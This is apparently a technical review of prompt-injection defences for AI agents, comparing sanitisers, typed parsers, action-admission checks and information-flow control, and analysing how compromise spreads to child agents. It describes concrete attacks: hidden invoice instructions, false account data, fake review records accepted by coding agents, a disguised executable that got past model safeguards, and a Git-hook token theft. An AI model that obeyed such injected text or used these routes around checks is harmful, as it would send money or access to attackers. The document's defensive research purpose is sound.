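PISanitizer finds an injection by ordering a model to obey it. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives each earlier token a weight when it generates the next one. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on the output. The method of Geng and colleagues works as follows:

1. A separate open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the document with the order "Do anything you are told to do in the following context." It generates a single token, so it never carries out the instruction.
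2. Software reads the attention weights from that token back to every token *k* of the document. The model has several layers, and each layer has *H* attention heads, which compute separate weights. The software averages the weights *a_k* over the heads of each layer *l* and keeps the highest average:

   *s_k* = max_l (1/*H*) Σ_h *a_k*^(*l*,*h*)

3. It smooths these scores along the text, finds the peaks, and merges peaks that lie close together into groups, because an instruction is usually an unbroken run of words.
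4. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score passes a threshold. Otherwise it leaves the document unchanged.
5. It repeats the process up to five times, in case the attacker has planted several instructions.

The software takes the highest layer average because only some layers react strongly to an injection, and averaging over all of them would dilute the signal. Attackers face a trade-off because wording that makes a model more likely to obey also tends to attract more attention, which makes the sanitiser more likely to delete it.

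Geng and colleagues tested it on LongBench, a collection of tasks with texts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Most of the injections were instructions to give a particular wrong answer. The table shows results for four of the six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and the attack combined several known tricks. Each dataset has its own quality measure, with a maximum of 1, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

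| Task | Quality, no attack | Quality under attack, undefended | Quality under attack, PISanitizer | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over several documents | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 66% | 1% |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 97% | 0% |
| Completing program code | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 73% | 0% |
| Matching a summary to a passage | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 27% | 1% |

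PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average from clean documents, and quality did not change. It deleted about 90% of the injected tokens from poisoned documents, but around a fifth of what it deleted there was genuine text. The deletions did the most damage to code, probably because a single missing symbol can break a program. Cleaning one document took about 1.8 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about ten seconds for the model to answer.

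The results are less reassuring for a purchasing agent. PISanitizer looks for any instruction a model might obey and does not distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. In a test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it lowered attack success from 48% to 3%, but it also lowered task success without an attack from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases in which it had done harm, and in 11 of them it had deleted an instruction that the task needed. In one case, it deleted a bill's request for payment by transfer to a particular account, which almost all invoices contain.

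CommandSans should do better with such bills because it was trained to leave requests addressed to people in place. In Das and colleagues' test it did no visible harm on the banking tasks, but AgentDojo has only 16 of those. Both tests used AgentDojo, yet undefended GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks in one and 82% in the other, so each sanitiser's figures can be compared only with the undefended figures from the same experiment.

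Rennervate, a system by Zhong and colleagues, also uses attention to choose which tokens to delete. It reads the attention of the agent's own model while the model responds, and a trained detector scores each token. If enough flagged tokens occur in a row, Rennervate also reports the document as an attack. Zhong and colleagues criticise other preventive methods for neutralising injections without reporting them. Rennervate needs access to the model's internals, so a company cannot use it with a closed model rented over the internet, whereas PISanitizer can clean text for any model.

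Chen and colleagues object that sanitisers have to process every input, which takes computing time and can damage the input's meaning. PISanitizer's timings suggest that the extra time is modest, but the deleted payment instructions support the concern about meaning.

### Passing on only the fields a task needs

A tool often returns far more data than the agent needs. To send an email, an agent might look up a contact and receive a phone number, a postal address and a comments field along with the email address. Each extra field is another place for an injected instruction. Such instructions also rarely look like a date or an email address. Yu and colleagues use both observations in a module called ParseData. When the agent decides to call a tool, its model first lists the data it expects, the format of each value and any limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the tool has run, the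 model receives the result in a separate prompt, with directions to ignore any instructions in the result and copy out only the listed values. The agent then continues with only those values.

Some tasks need a long text, such as an email the user wants summarised. For these, a module called CheckTool shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. The text passes if the model makes no such attempt. Otherwise, the runtime either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call.

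The table gives the AgentDojo results against the strongest attack.

| Model | Defence | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | ParseData | 54.6% | 54.3% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | ParseData and CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ParseData | 38.1% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
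| Llama-3.1-70B | ParseData and CheckTool | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| qwen3-32b | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| qwen3-32b | ParseData | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| qwen3-32b | ParseData and CheckTool | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

Using both modules together stops almost all attacks, but it also cuts the number of tasks qwen3-32b can complete by nearly half. Yu and colleagues found that CheckTool sometimes misclassifies ordinary data as a trigger and deletes information the task requires, especially with models that reason at length. They also tested a defence that limits the agent to the tools its task needs, without cleaning any data. With gpt-oss-120b, this cut attack success to 5.7%, close to ParseData's result, while task success without an attack rose slightly to 64.9%. Restricting tools may therefore be a better first step for an agent with a narrow job.

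Yu and colleagues give no delay figures, but the extra model calls in their procedure would add some delay. ParseData adds two model calls for every tool call, and CheckTool adds one or two more. With both modules, an agent that makes ten tool calls to process an invoice would need 30 to 40 extra model calls.

The model that extracts the values also reads the poisoned text, so an attacker can try to fool it as the email fooled GPT-4. The prompts that Yu and colleagues publish rely on the same model to follow the formats. Ordinary code could check the formats more reliably, since a field that accepts only digits cannot contain a sentence. A typed parser of this kind might handle the manufacturer's two PDFs as follows.

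| Field and format | From the hidden-instruction PDF | From the false-account PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier: a name on the company's list | The supplier's name | The supplier's name |
| Invoice number: up to 20 letters and digits | The genuine number | The genuine number |
| Amount: a number, in euros | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Account: a valid international bank account number | The supplier's account | The attacker's account |
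| All other text | Nothing, so the white line is gone | Nothing |

The order to start a child agent never reaches the purchasing agent, but the false account number passes because it belongs to a real account and has the right format. Yu and colleagues call this "parameter hijacking" and acknowledge that their defence does not stop it. The hidden-instruction PDF could cause the same problem if the white line includes the attacker's account number and the extracting model copies it into the account field. A free-text field for remarks would also let whole sentences through again, so the parser's protection depends on how tightly the company restricts what each field can contain.

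### Retrieval databases, memory and training data

A company can clean documents when it adds them to a retrieval database or each time a search returns them. Cleaning them on entry takes less computing time in the long run. At 1.8 seconds each, PISanitizer would take about 50 hours to clean 100,000 documents on one processor, but it would not delay later searches. If the company keeps the originals, it can clean them again when it gets a better sanitiser.

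The LongBench results partly support this use, because several of the tasks require a model to read many documents or passages together, as it does after a search. However, none of the tasks involves searching a poisoned database. The results also measure the removal of instructions, while the passages in *PoisonedRAG* and *ToxicRAG* mislead a model with false statements. Geng and colleagues state that PISanitizer cannot stop a passage that merely claims a malicious software package is the best one for the job.

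Sanitisation protects an agent's memory best when it is applied to documents before the agent reads them. If a sanitiser deletes "remember that this supplier has a new account", the false entry may never be saved. Cleaning the memory afterwards is harder, because a false account number contains no instruction to detect. CommandSans might also delete a genuine entry such as "always send reports as PDF files", because it is an instruction addressed to an AI. The tests of CommandSans, PISanitizer and tool-result parsing did not cover memories that last from one session to the next, so this use is supported by reasoning rather than experiments.

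Token removal suits fine-tuning data even less. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions consist largely of instructions, so a sanitiser that removed them would remove what the model is meant to learn from. This is also why Das and colleagues could use such a collection to train CommandSans. Cleaning fine-tuning data has to mean choosing sources and discarding whole examples. A filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, but it would probably miss a backdoor written in ordinary sentences. The sanitiser experiments provide no evidence on either point, because they all cleaned inputs to models that were already trained.

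## Why can harmful data still pass a sanitiser?

A sanitiser has to classify language using only what the document contains. An attacker can reword an instruction until it passes, or send a false statement that contains no instruction.

### What a database can do and a model cannot

Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, work without recognising malicious input. If an attacker enters a database command as a supplier's name, the database searches for a supplier with that name and does not run the command, whatever it is.

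A language model has no equivalent, because it interprets an invoice and any marks around it together as language. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave six models data in JSON, a common format that uses punctuation to separate fields. When a quotation mark belongs to the text inside a field, software puts a backslash before it, and any ordinary JSON parser then treats it as text. The models often did not, and text inside one field that imitated other fields changed their answers in 31 to 43% of attempts. With GPT-5.2, the attack worked about as often when the researchers used unrelated symbols instead of quotation marks. A program can look for the exact characters that SQL injection needs, but a rough imitation may be enough to mislead a model.

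Marks and escaping therefore cannot give a model the guarantee that parameterised queries give a database, so a filter has to judge what a text means. A filter that reads only the text cannot always judge correctly, because the same sentence can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. "Send the report to this address" is suspicious in a stranger's email but legitimate in meeting minutes that an employee has asked the agent to act on.

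The comparison does not cover error rates, so it does not prove that every filter is useless. A filter with a few errors may be good enough for some jobs. A company can also restore a strict separation outside the model, for instance with a parser whose amount field accepts only digits. Even with a database's perfect separation, however, a parameterised query will store a false account number just as it would a true one.

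### Attackers who adapt

The low attack success rates that developers report for sanitisers mostly come from tests with fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, designed and refined against each defence. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero.

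The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences at all, rather than how much it would cost. In one method, a language model proposed an injection, received feedback on how the defended agent reacted, and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. In another, they trained the attacking model on the results of its own attempts. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

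Four of the twelve defences are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The table shows their results on part of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Filter | Task success, no attack | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adaptive attack | Median attempts until first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
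| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard appears to solve the problem when judged only by the fixed attack, but it stops the agent from completing about half its work. The adaptive figures count a scenario as lost if any of up to 800 attempts worked, so they do not measure the chance that a single email succeeds. Most single attempts fail. In the contest, fewer than 1% of submissions worked against some combinations of model and defence, but contestants eventually succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. The filters roughly doubled or tripled the number of attempts an attacker needed, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

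Their search also received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger who emails invoices would not see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less information. The attacker did not know which defence it faced, learned only whether its injections had worked, and had six rounds to improve each one. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, attack success still rose from 0% to 28.0% for PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, which cleans tool results before the agent reads them. The agent's model made a large difference, since PIGuard's figure rose only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither study tested CommandSans or PISanitizer, and those tools' low attack success rates against fixed attacks are weak evidence that they would do better against adaptive ones.

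Newer models resist more of the known attacks. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in which people broke all 13 models, with over 8,000 successful injections across 41 scenarios. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

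The same researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and leaderboards while they made up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in 66 scenarios. None of the six others did so in more than 10, and three open models did so in one each. The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. After 150 attempts per scenario, agents running the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash had not broken Argon in any scenario, while agents running Argon itself had broken it in 13.

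Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences for these tests, so the results show how the models perform without sanitisers. The injections asked for harmless actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading, and a model might be more likely to refuse a payment to a stranger. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, they left the external defences on and attacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 2 for an earlier published attack.

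### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a deliberately simple sanitiser. A language model receives the user's task and each tool result, and removes whatever looks like an injection. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 58% to 0%, while task success without an attack fell from 83% to 74%. The sanitiser also did well on three other benchmarks. The researchers take these results partly as a good sign for their sanitiser, but also as a warning about the tests. If such a simple defence gets a perfect score, the test can no longer be used to tell a good defence from a mediocre one.

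Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame weak attacks, programming errors and badly chosen measures for unreliable benchmark results. Their sanitiser still let through 16% of attacks in the Agent Security Bench, but that benchmark counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, including some harmless tools. The InjecAgent benchmark does not measure whether the agent completes its task, so a filter that deleted everything would score very well. Its "enhanced" attacks worked less well than its basic ones, apparently because they were so obviously malicious. The researchers published corrected versions of two benchmarks and added attacks that a language model refines against the defence, which exposed failures that the static attacks had not.

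A low attack success rate may come from the model rather than the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any sanitiser tested with that model and attack will seem nearly perfect.

CommandSans, PISanitizer and ParseData all have AgentDojo results from fixed attacks, so this criticism applies to them too. Their figures for how many harmless tasks an agent fails because of the sanitiser are more reliable than their figures for protection, because those failures do not depend on how strong the attacks are.

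### False data contains nothing to remove

The false-account PDF differs from a genuine invoice only in the digits of the account number. Better training would not help a filter that reads only the invoice, because nothing in the document shows whether that number is correct. A filter that deleted every account number would also stop genuine payments.

An attacker has more room to insert false data when the user leaves more of the task to outside data. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks on this basis. A request to change an address to one the user supplies leaves nothing to outside data. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action but leaves the amount and the payee to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action open too. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and in 54.2% when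 the user had left the action open. On an open task, the attacker can write the injection as another ordinary item on the list, and a filter that looks for commands may miss it. Companies buy agents largely so that employees don't have to specify everything, so many of a purchasing agent's tasks will leave at least the payment details open.

An attacker can also make false data look as if it came from a trusted source. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They divide what the model reads into instructions *I*, trusted data *T*, such as the sender's address that the email system fills in, and untrusted data *U*, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds a text *A* to the untrusted part. In an ordinary injected instruction, the model behaves as if *A* were part of the instructions:

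LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, it behaves as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

At the manufacturer, a stranger's email might contain a fake second email in which the finance director confirms a supplier's new bank account. The email system has recorded one message from a stranger, but the model may read it as two and treat the second as genuine. The false-account PDF is a simpler case, because everyone knows that the invoice containing the attacker's account number came from outside. In both cases the agent still does the task the company gave it, but uses false information.

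Choi and colleagues ran 935 ordinary injections and 108 data injections against an agent using GPT-5.2. Without added defences, 0.2% of the ordinary injections and 49.1% of the data injections succeeded. The filter Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the ordinary injections and none of the data injections. Another defence, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of the 14. The comparison exposed few attacks because the actions matched the request.

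Stripping punctuation from untrusted fields worked better. In the JSON test it cut attack success to 3% or less, but correct answers without an attack also fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web links and file paths need punctuation. Another defence added a random code, which an attacker cannot guess, to the names of genuine fields. This lowered attack success against the agent from 49.1% to 28.7% and hardly affected its normal work. It failed mainly when the attacker added an extra entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false payment in a list of transactions that the agent had to add up.

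The researchers demonstrated the problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In each, they got an agent to accept a malicious code change without reading it, because the description of the change contained what looked like the record of a completed review. All three asked the user for approval first, but the reasoning they displayed made the change look safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

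### Two illustrative calculations

Even a filter with good error rates can be hard to live with when attacks are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company. Suppose that a large firm's agents read 100,000 documents a day, that 10 of them are poisoned, and that a filter detects 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones:

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

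False alarms: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Only about one alarm in 54 is real. If an employee needs three minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 25 hours of work a day. Someone who has just dismissed 50 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. The filter also misses one poisoned document every two days on average. True and false alarms would be equally common only if the filter flagged about one clean document in 10,500.

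The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5% is not pessimistic. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that stopped every attack in its AgentDojo tests but raised false alarms in 2.06 to 5.15% of harmless cases. If those rates applied to single documents, the firm would have about 2,100 to 5,100 false alarms a day. A firm can avoid checking alarms by hand if the software deletes suspicious passages automatically, but then some genuine documents lose text and nobody notices.

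The second illustrative calculation concerns an attacker who keeps trying. If the filter misses 5% of poisoned documents and the attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An attack that gets through the filter succeeds only if the agent also acts on the text. If the agent does so half the time, the chance of at least one successful attack falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

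Both results assume that the attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. Twenty copies of the same PDF will probably all pass or all fail, and a company that blocks a sender after the first alarm prevents further attempts from that sender. An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker had broken Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the figure after 320 attempts would have been about 26%, but it was 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the gap could be partly luck, but such a gap would be expected if agents share notes.

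### Checking where an action goes

A company can accept that some harmful text will reach the model and check what the agent then tries to do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, this kind of check is easier for secrets, which the company knows in advance, than for text it does not know, such as the attacker's account number.

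*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) separates cleaning data from deciding whether to let an action through, called admission. A sanitiser with fixed rules removes text that looks like instructions and keeps a copy of what it removed. When the agent tries to send an email, share a file or make a payment, separate code checks the target, such as the address or account.

The check relies on typed fields, which are parts of a tool's result with a declared kind of content, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of an earlier bank transfer. SPILLWAY keeps an index of the targets it finds in these fields when the agent uses read-only tools. The user may name any target. A target that appears in tool results but not in the user's request passes only if it is in the index and does not also appear in free text, such as the body of an email, though a few fixed rules allow exceptions. Otherwise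 the check refuses the action, and a second language model, the judge, may restore some refused actions. The judge never rules on a target that was in the text the sanitiser removed.

If the attacker can write only free text, the lookup is guaranteed to refuse every target that the attacker has supplied and the user has not named, however persuasive the wording. Such a target can then get through only via a fixed rule or the judge. This guarantee covers where an action goes but not what it contains, so an agent could still send an attacker's text to a legitimate customer. It also fails if the attacker can write to a typed field.

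In tests of SPILLWAY with three models and four groups of AgentDojo tasks, the standard attack never succeeded, and agents completed more of their tasks under attack than with any other defence tested. That result deserves some caution, because one of the sanitiser's rules removes text in that attack's format. A set of injections from an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded in 0.6% of cases on average, but Lim and colleagues replayed those injections without refining them against SPILLWAY. The lookup also refuses some legitimate actions, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes, which the judge is meant to let through.

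Under these rules, the lookup would refuse both the payment requested in the hidden-instruction PDF and the payment to the false account, because each account appears only in its PDF's text. However, the judge could overrule the second refusal. The sanitiser removes claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new number, but the false-account PDF only lists a number. The judge would have to decide whether an employee who asked the agent to pay this invoice meant this account, and it might well approve the payment. In one test without the sanitiser, the judge approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the task was to pay a bill.

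A genuine invoice would also be refused, since its account number is in the PDF's text too. The manufacturer might try to avoid this by having a parser copy the number from each PDF into a typed account field. If SPILLWAY then trusts that field, the protection is lost because the attacker's number enters the index along with the genuine ones.

### Limiting what untrusted data can influence

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), goes further and controls how data moves through the whole task, a technique called information-flow control. One model writes a program from the employee's request without reading any untrusted data. A second model extracts values from the documents but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels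 against the company's policy.

The hidden-instruction PDF cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the PDF. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They also point out that such designs suit a limited range of tasks. For example, an agent can hardly plan how to complete a to-do list it has not read.

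A defence that keeps instructions out of an agent's plan can still let false values in. When Choi and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, 25.0% of their data injections succeeded because the second model extracted the wrong values. With the normal policies, 23.1% succeeded, which the researchers traced to a programming error that lost some labels. A strict version, which also tracks data that influences a decision indirectly, stopped every attack. But when there was no attack, it completed only 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

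Other tests also show that agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote its published result of 53.6% of tasks completed on AgentDojo, while the undefended agent in their own runs completed 83.0%. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models they tested.

Later designs try to keep the protection while losing less work. ROPE, also from Ma and colleagues, allows a sensitive value such as a payee only if the value traces back to the user. In their tests, it reduced task success by at most 7 percentage points, and adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any type of task. Lim and colleagues then compared ROPE with their own design, SPILLWAY, and report that attacks got past ROPE in three of seven groups of tasks, while SPILLWAY stopped them all.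 Each team found its own design better, and nobody has yet published an independent comparison.

How such a system handles the false-account PDF depends on the policy the manufacturer writes. If the policy requires a payee's account to come from the supplier register or from an employee, the interpreter blocks the payment whatever the PDF contains. If the policy accepts account numbers from invoices, the system works as designed and the payment goes through. Choi and colleagues consider good policies hard to write because agents handle so many kinds of data and action. The labels also record only where a number came from, so the payment satisfies even the stricter policy if the attacker has already changed the supplier's entry in the register.

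## What does a child agent inherit from a compromised parent?

If the PDF with hidden instructions gets past the manufacturer's sanitiser, the attacker's text is in the purchasing agent's context when that agent next starts a child. The runtime largely determines what the child receives. Some runtimes pass on little more than a short prompt, while others copy the parent's tools, credentials and whole conversation.

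### A spawn, step by step

If the purchasing agent has read the PDF and then starts a child agent to compare delivery notes with orders, the attacker's text or excess authority can pass to the child at almost every step.

1. An attacker who steers the parent's model can trigger the tool call that starts a child, or change what an ordinary one asks for.
2. When the parent's model writes the child's prompt, it may copy in the hidden line or restate the attacker's goal in new words. A sanitiser that checks only outside documents never sees this text.
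3. The runtime may add the parent's memory to the child's context, either all of it or a selected part. A full copy includes the hidden line even if the parent's model ignored it.
4. The runtime gives the child its tools. This is where excess authority passes most easily, because a child that only needs to read documents may also get the payment tool.
5. The child gains access to credentials. Li and colleagues note that coding agents keep credentials in configuration files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to each program), and that every child inherits them. In their tests, a process could also read API keys from another process of the same user. A shorter tool list therefore doesn't keep a key from a child that still has a shell.
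6. The child runs until its task ends or, if it is persistent, for much longer. A persistent child keeps its context, so an attacker's instruction can stay active through many later tasks.
7. If the child has read a poisoned document, its final report can carry the attacker's text back up to a parent that was clean.

Runtimes label each report with its sender, and Li and colleagues tested whether a child could fake that label. Claude Code rewrote the fake label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report in JSON. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged, so the fake label looked exactly like a real one. The researchers did not measure whether any model treated the fake label as real. Gemini CLI's method may protect less than it seems to, since Choi and colleagues found that models often misread escaped JSON.

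### A model of parents and children

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent and ask how the damage spreads. They model the agents as a tree, where the main agent is the root and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent *a* has a role ρ(*a*), a memory *m*(*a*) and a set of capabilities, such as starting or stopping children. Each role *r* has a set τ(*r*) of tools and other resources that an agent in that role may use.

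The model then states invariants, which are conditions that a secure system must never break. The memory invariant depends on how much the child *b* is supposed to receive from its parent *a*:

- full inheritance: *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*)
- partial inheritance: *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*), the part of its memory that the parent selects
- no inheritance: *m*(*b*) ⊆ ∅

The resource invariant says that a child may use only what its role allows:

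Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*))

A further invariant allows only an agent's direct parent or the main agent to stop it.

These conditions limit how much a child inherits, but what it inherits can still be unsafe. A full copy of a poisoned memory satisfies the memory invariant if the child is supposed to get a full copy. The resource invariant allows a child whose role is to pay invoices to have the payment tool, even if the attacker chose which invoices it pays.

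### Four failures in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested their model mainly on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the tampered Cline package installed. They ran version 3.13 in an isolated container with mostly default settings, but switched on command-line access. OpenClaw's child agents are either session-based, holding a continuing conversation, or task-oriented, doing one job and returning the result.

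A session-based child receives the parent's full memory, whatever its task. To show this, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it start a child to tell jokes about history. They didn't tell the child about the file, but it read the file out when a message to it contained "popcorn". If every spawn copies the full memory, one injected instruction in the main agent's memory reaches all its descendants. A task-oriented child gets the instruction only if its starting prompt includes that part of the memory.

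OpenClaw also has no role-based access control. By default, a child gets every tool except four that manage sessions. The researchers disguised a program as a music file to get around the model's own safeguards. They then told a child, whose starting prompt had nothing to do with running programs, to make the file executable, run it and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw blocked none of these steps, and the program ran again after a restart.

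The third failure is that parent and child can work from stale copies of information. In the test, the main agent read a shared file that said "SAFE" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a child replaced the contents with "COMPROMISED". OpenClaw did not notify either agent of the other's change, so the record still listed the file as verified when it was no longer safe.

Finally, a child can stop its siblings. The main agent started one child to update the price of Bitcoin every ten seconds and another to report the price every half hour. When the researchers told the reporting child to stop the updating child, it did. An attacker could use this to stop a child that checks the other agents' work.

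Cai and colleagues reproduced the failures with models from five vendors and conclude that the framework is at fault. This is convincing for the missing access control, because changing the model does not add a check to the software. However, they gave the agents their instructions directly and report no success rates, so the tests show what OpenClaw permits after a compromise but not how often an attack would work. The disguised music file suggests that a model's own safeguards still make some difference.

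They compared OpenClaw with two other open-source agents, Hermes and Agent Zero, which have only task-oriented children.

| Failure | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory inheritance | Yes | No, a child starts with a prompt for its role |
| Missing access control | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| Stale copies | Yes | Yes, a running child gets no updates |
| Termination of siblings | Yes | No, because the attack needs a session-based child |

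Hermes also checks commands for certain keywords and asks the user to confirm the critical ones. The researchers describe working attacks only for OpenClaw, so the evidence on Hermes and Agent Zero is weaker. The researchers attribute the better results of these two systems mostly to missing features rather than deliberate protection, so a new feature could bring the same failures.

### Why cleaning the parent does not clean a running child

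Suppose the purchasing agent reads the hidden-instruction PDF at 10:00 and starts a child with a full copy of its memory at 10:01. At 10:05 an employee notices the white line and deletes it from the parent's memory. The child still has it, because the runtime made a separate copy and does not update it. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, where ε is the attacker's text, *t*₀ the time of the spawn and *t*₁ the time of the deletion:

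ε ∉ *m*(*a*) at *t*₁, but ε ∈ *m*(*b*) = *m*(*a*) at *t*₀

The same gap affects corrections. If the employee tells the parent at 10:06 never to pay the new account, the instruction does not reach the child.

Cai and colleagues derive this result from how the software copies memory. Their shared-file experiment shows a related problem, but they did not test deleting an instruction from a parent while its child was running. Their reasoning is still hard to dispute for any runtime that copies memory once and never updates the copy.

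The manufacturer would therefore have to find and stop every child the purchasing agent had started since 10:00, including the children's own children, which may be difficult. When Li and colleagues tried to stop a background task in Claude Code, the software reported success, but the process kept running. If a child finishes before anyone stops it, its report may put the attacker's text back into the memory the employee has just cleaned.

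### Permissions in three coding tools

A child can inherit its parent's permissions even if it inherits none of its memory. Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by having agents try to write a file outside the workspace, the folder an agent is supposed to work in. They tested each tool in its default permission mode, a mode for editing files, and a mode that bypasses the usual restrictions. They replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls, so the outcome depended only on the software and not on whether a model would attempt the write.

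In all 45 runs, five for each of the nine combinations of tool and mode, the child could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. The children gained no permissions beyond their parents', but they lost none either, so starting a child for a smaller job did not reduce what an attacker could do through it.

The experiment covers one kind of permission in one version of each product. It involved no live model, so it could not measure how often a compromised parent would start a harmful child. If the purchasing agent's runtime worked the same way, the child that compares delivery notes could also pay invoices of up to 10,000 euros, unless the manufacturer restricted it separately.

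### The Google ADK case

An agent can also trigger another agent that has more authority than it does. Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of software for building agents, in a public GitHub repository, which it used AI agents to help run. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) reports that he and his colleagues at the firm Pillar Security found a way to attack one of these agents through another.

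The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026) describes how an attacker could use one agent to start another. Anyone could submit a problem report, and an analysis agent read each new one and posted a comment from an account called adk-bot. A repair agent, which could change code, started whenever an authorised account posted the command "/adk-issue-fix", and adk-bot was authorised. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a problem report telling the analysis agent to post the command, which would start the repair agent.

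The repair agent's software accepted only commands that began with "gh" or "git", but the agent could also write files. Git can run programs called hooks, so the agent could save an attacker's program as a hook and have Git run it. The Pillar researchers ran their own code this way and copied adk-bot's access token. The repair agent could also reach a Google API key and a Google Cloud credential. Its configuration listed permissions for a different token from the one it used. Nobody outside Google knows exactly what adk-bot's token allowed, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have changed the main version of the code.

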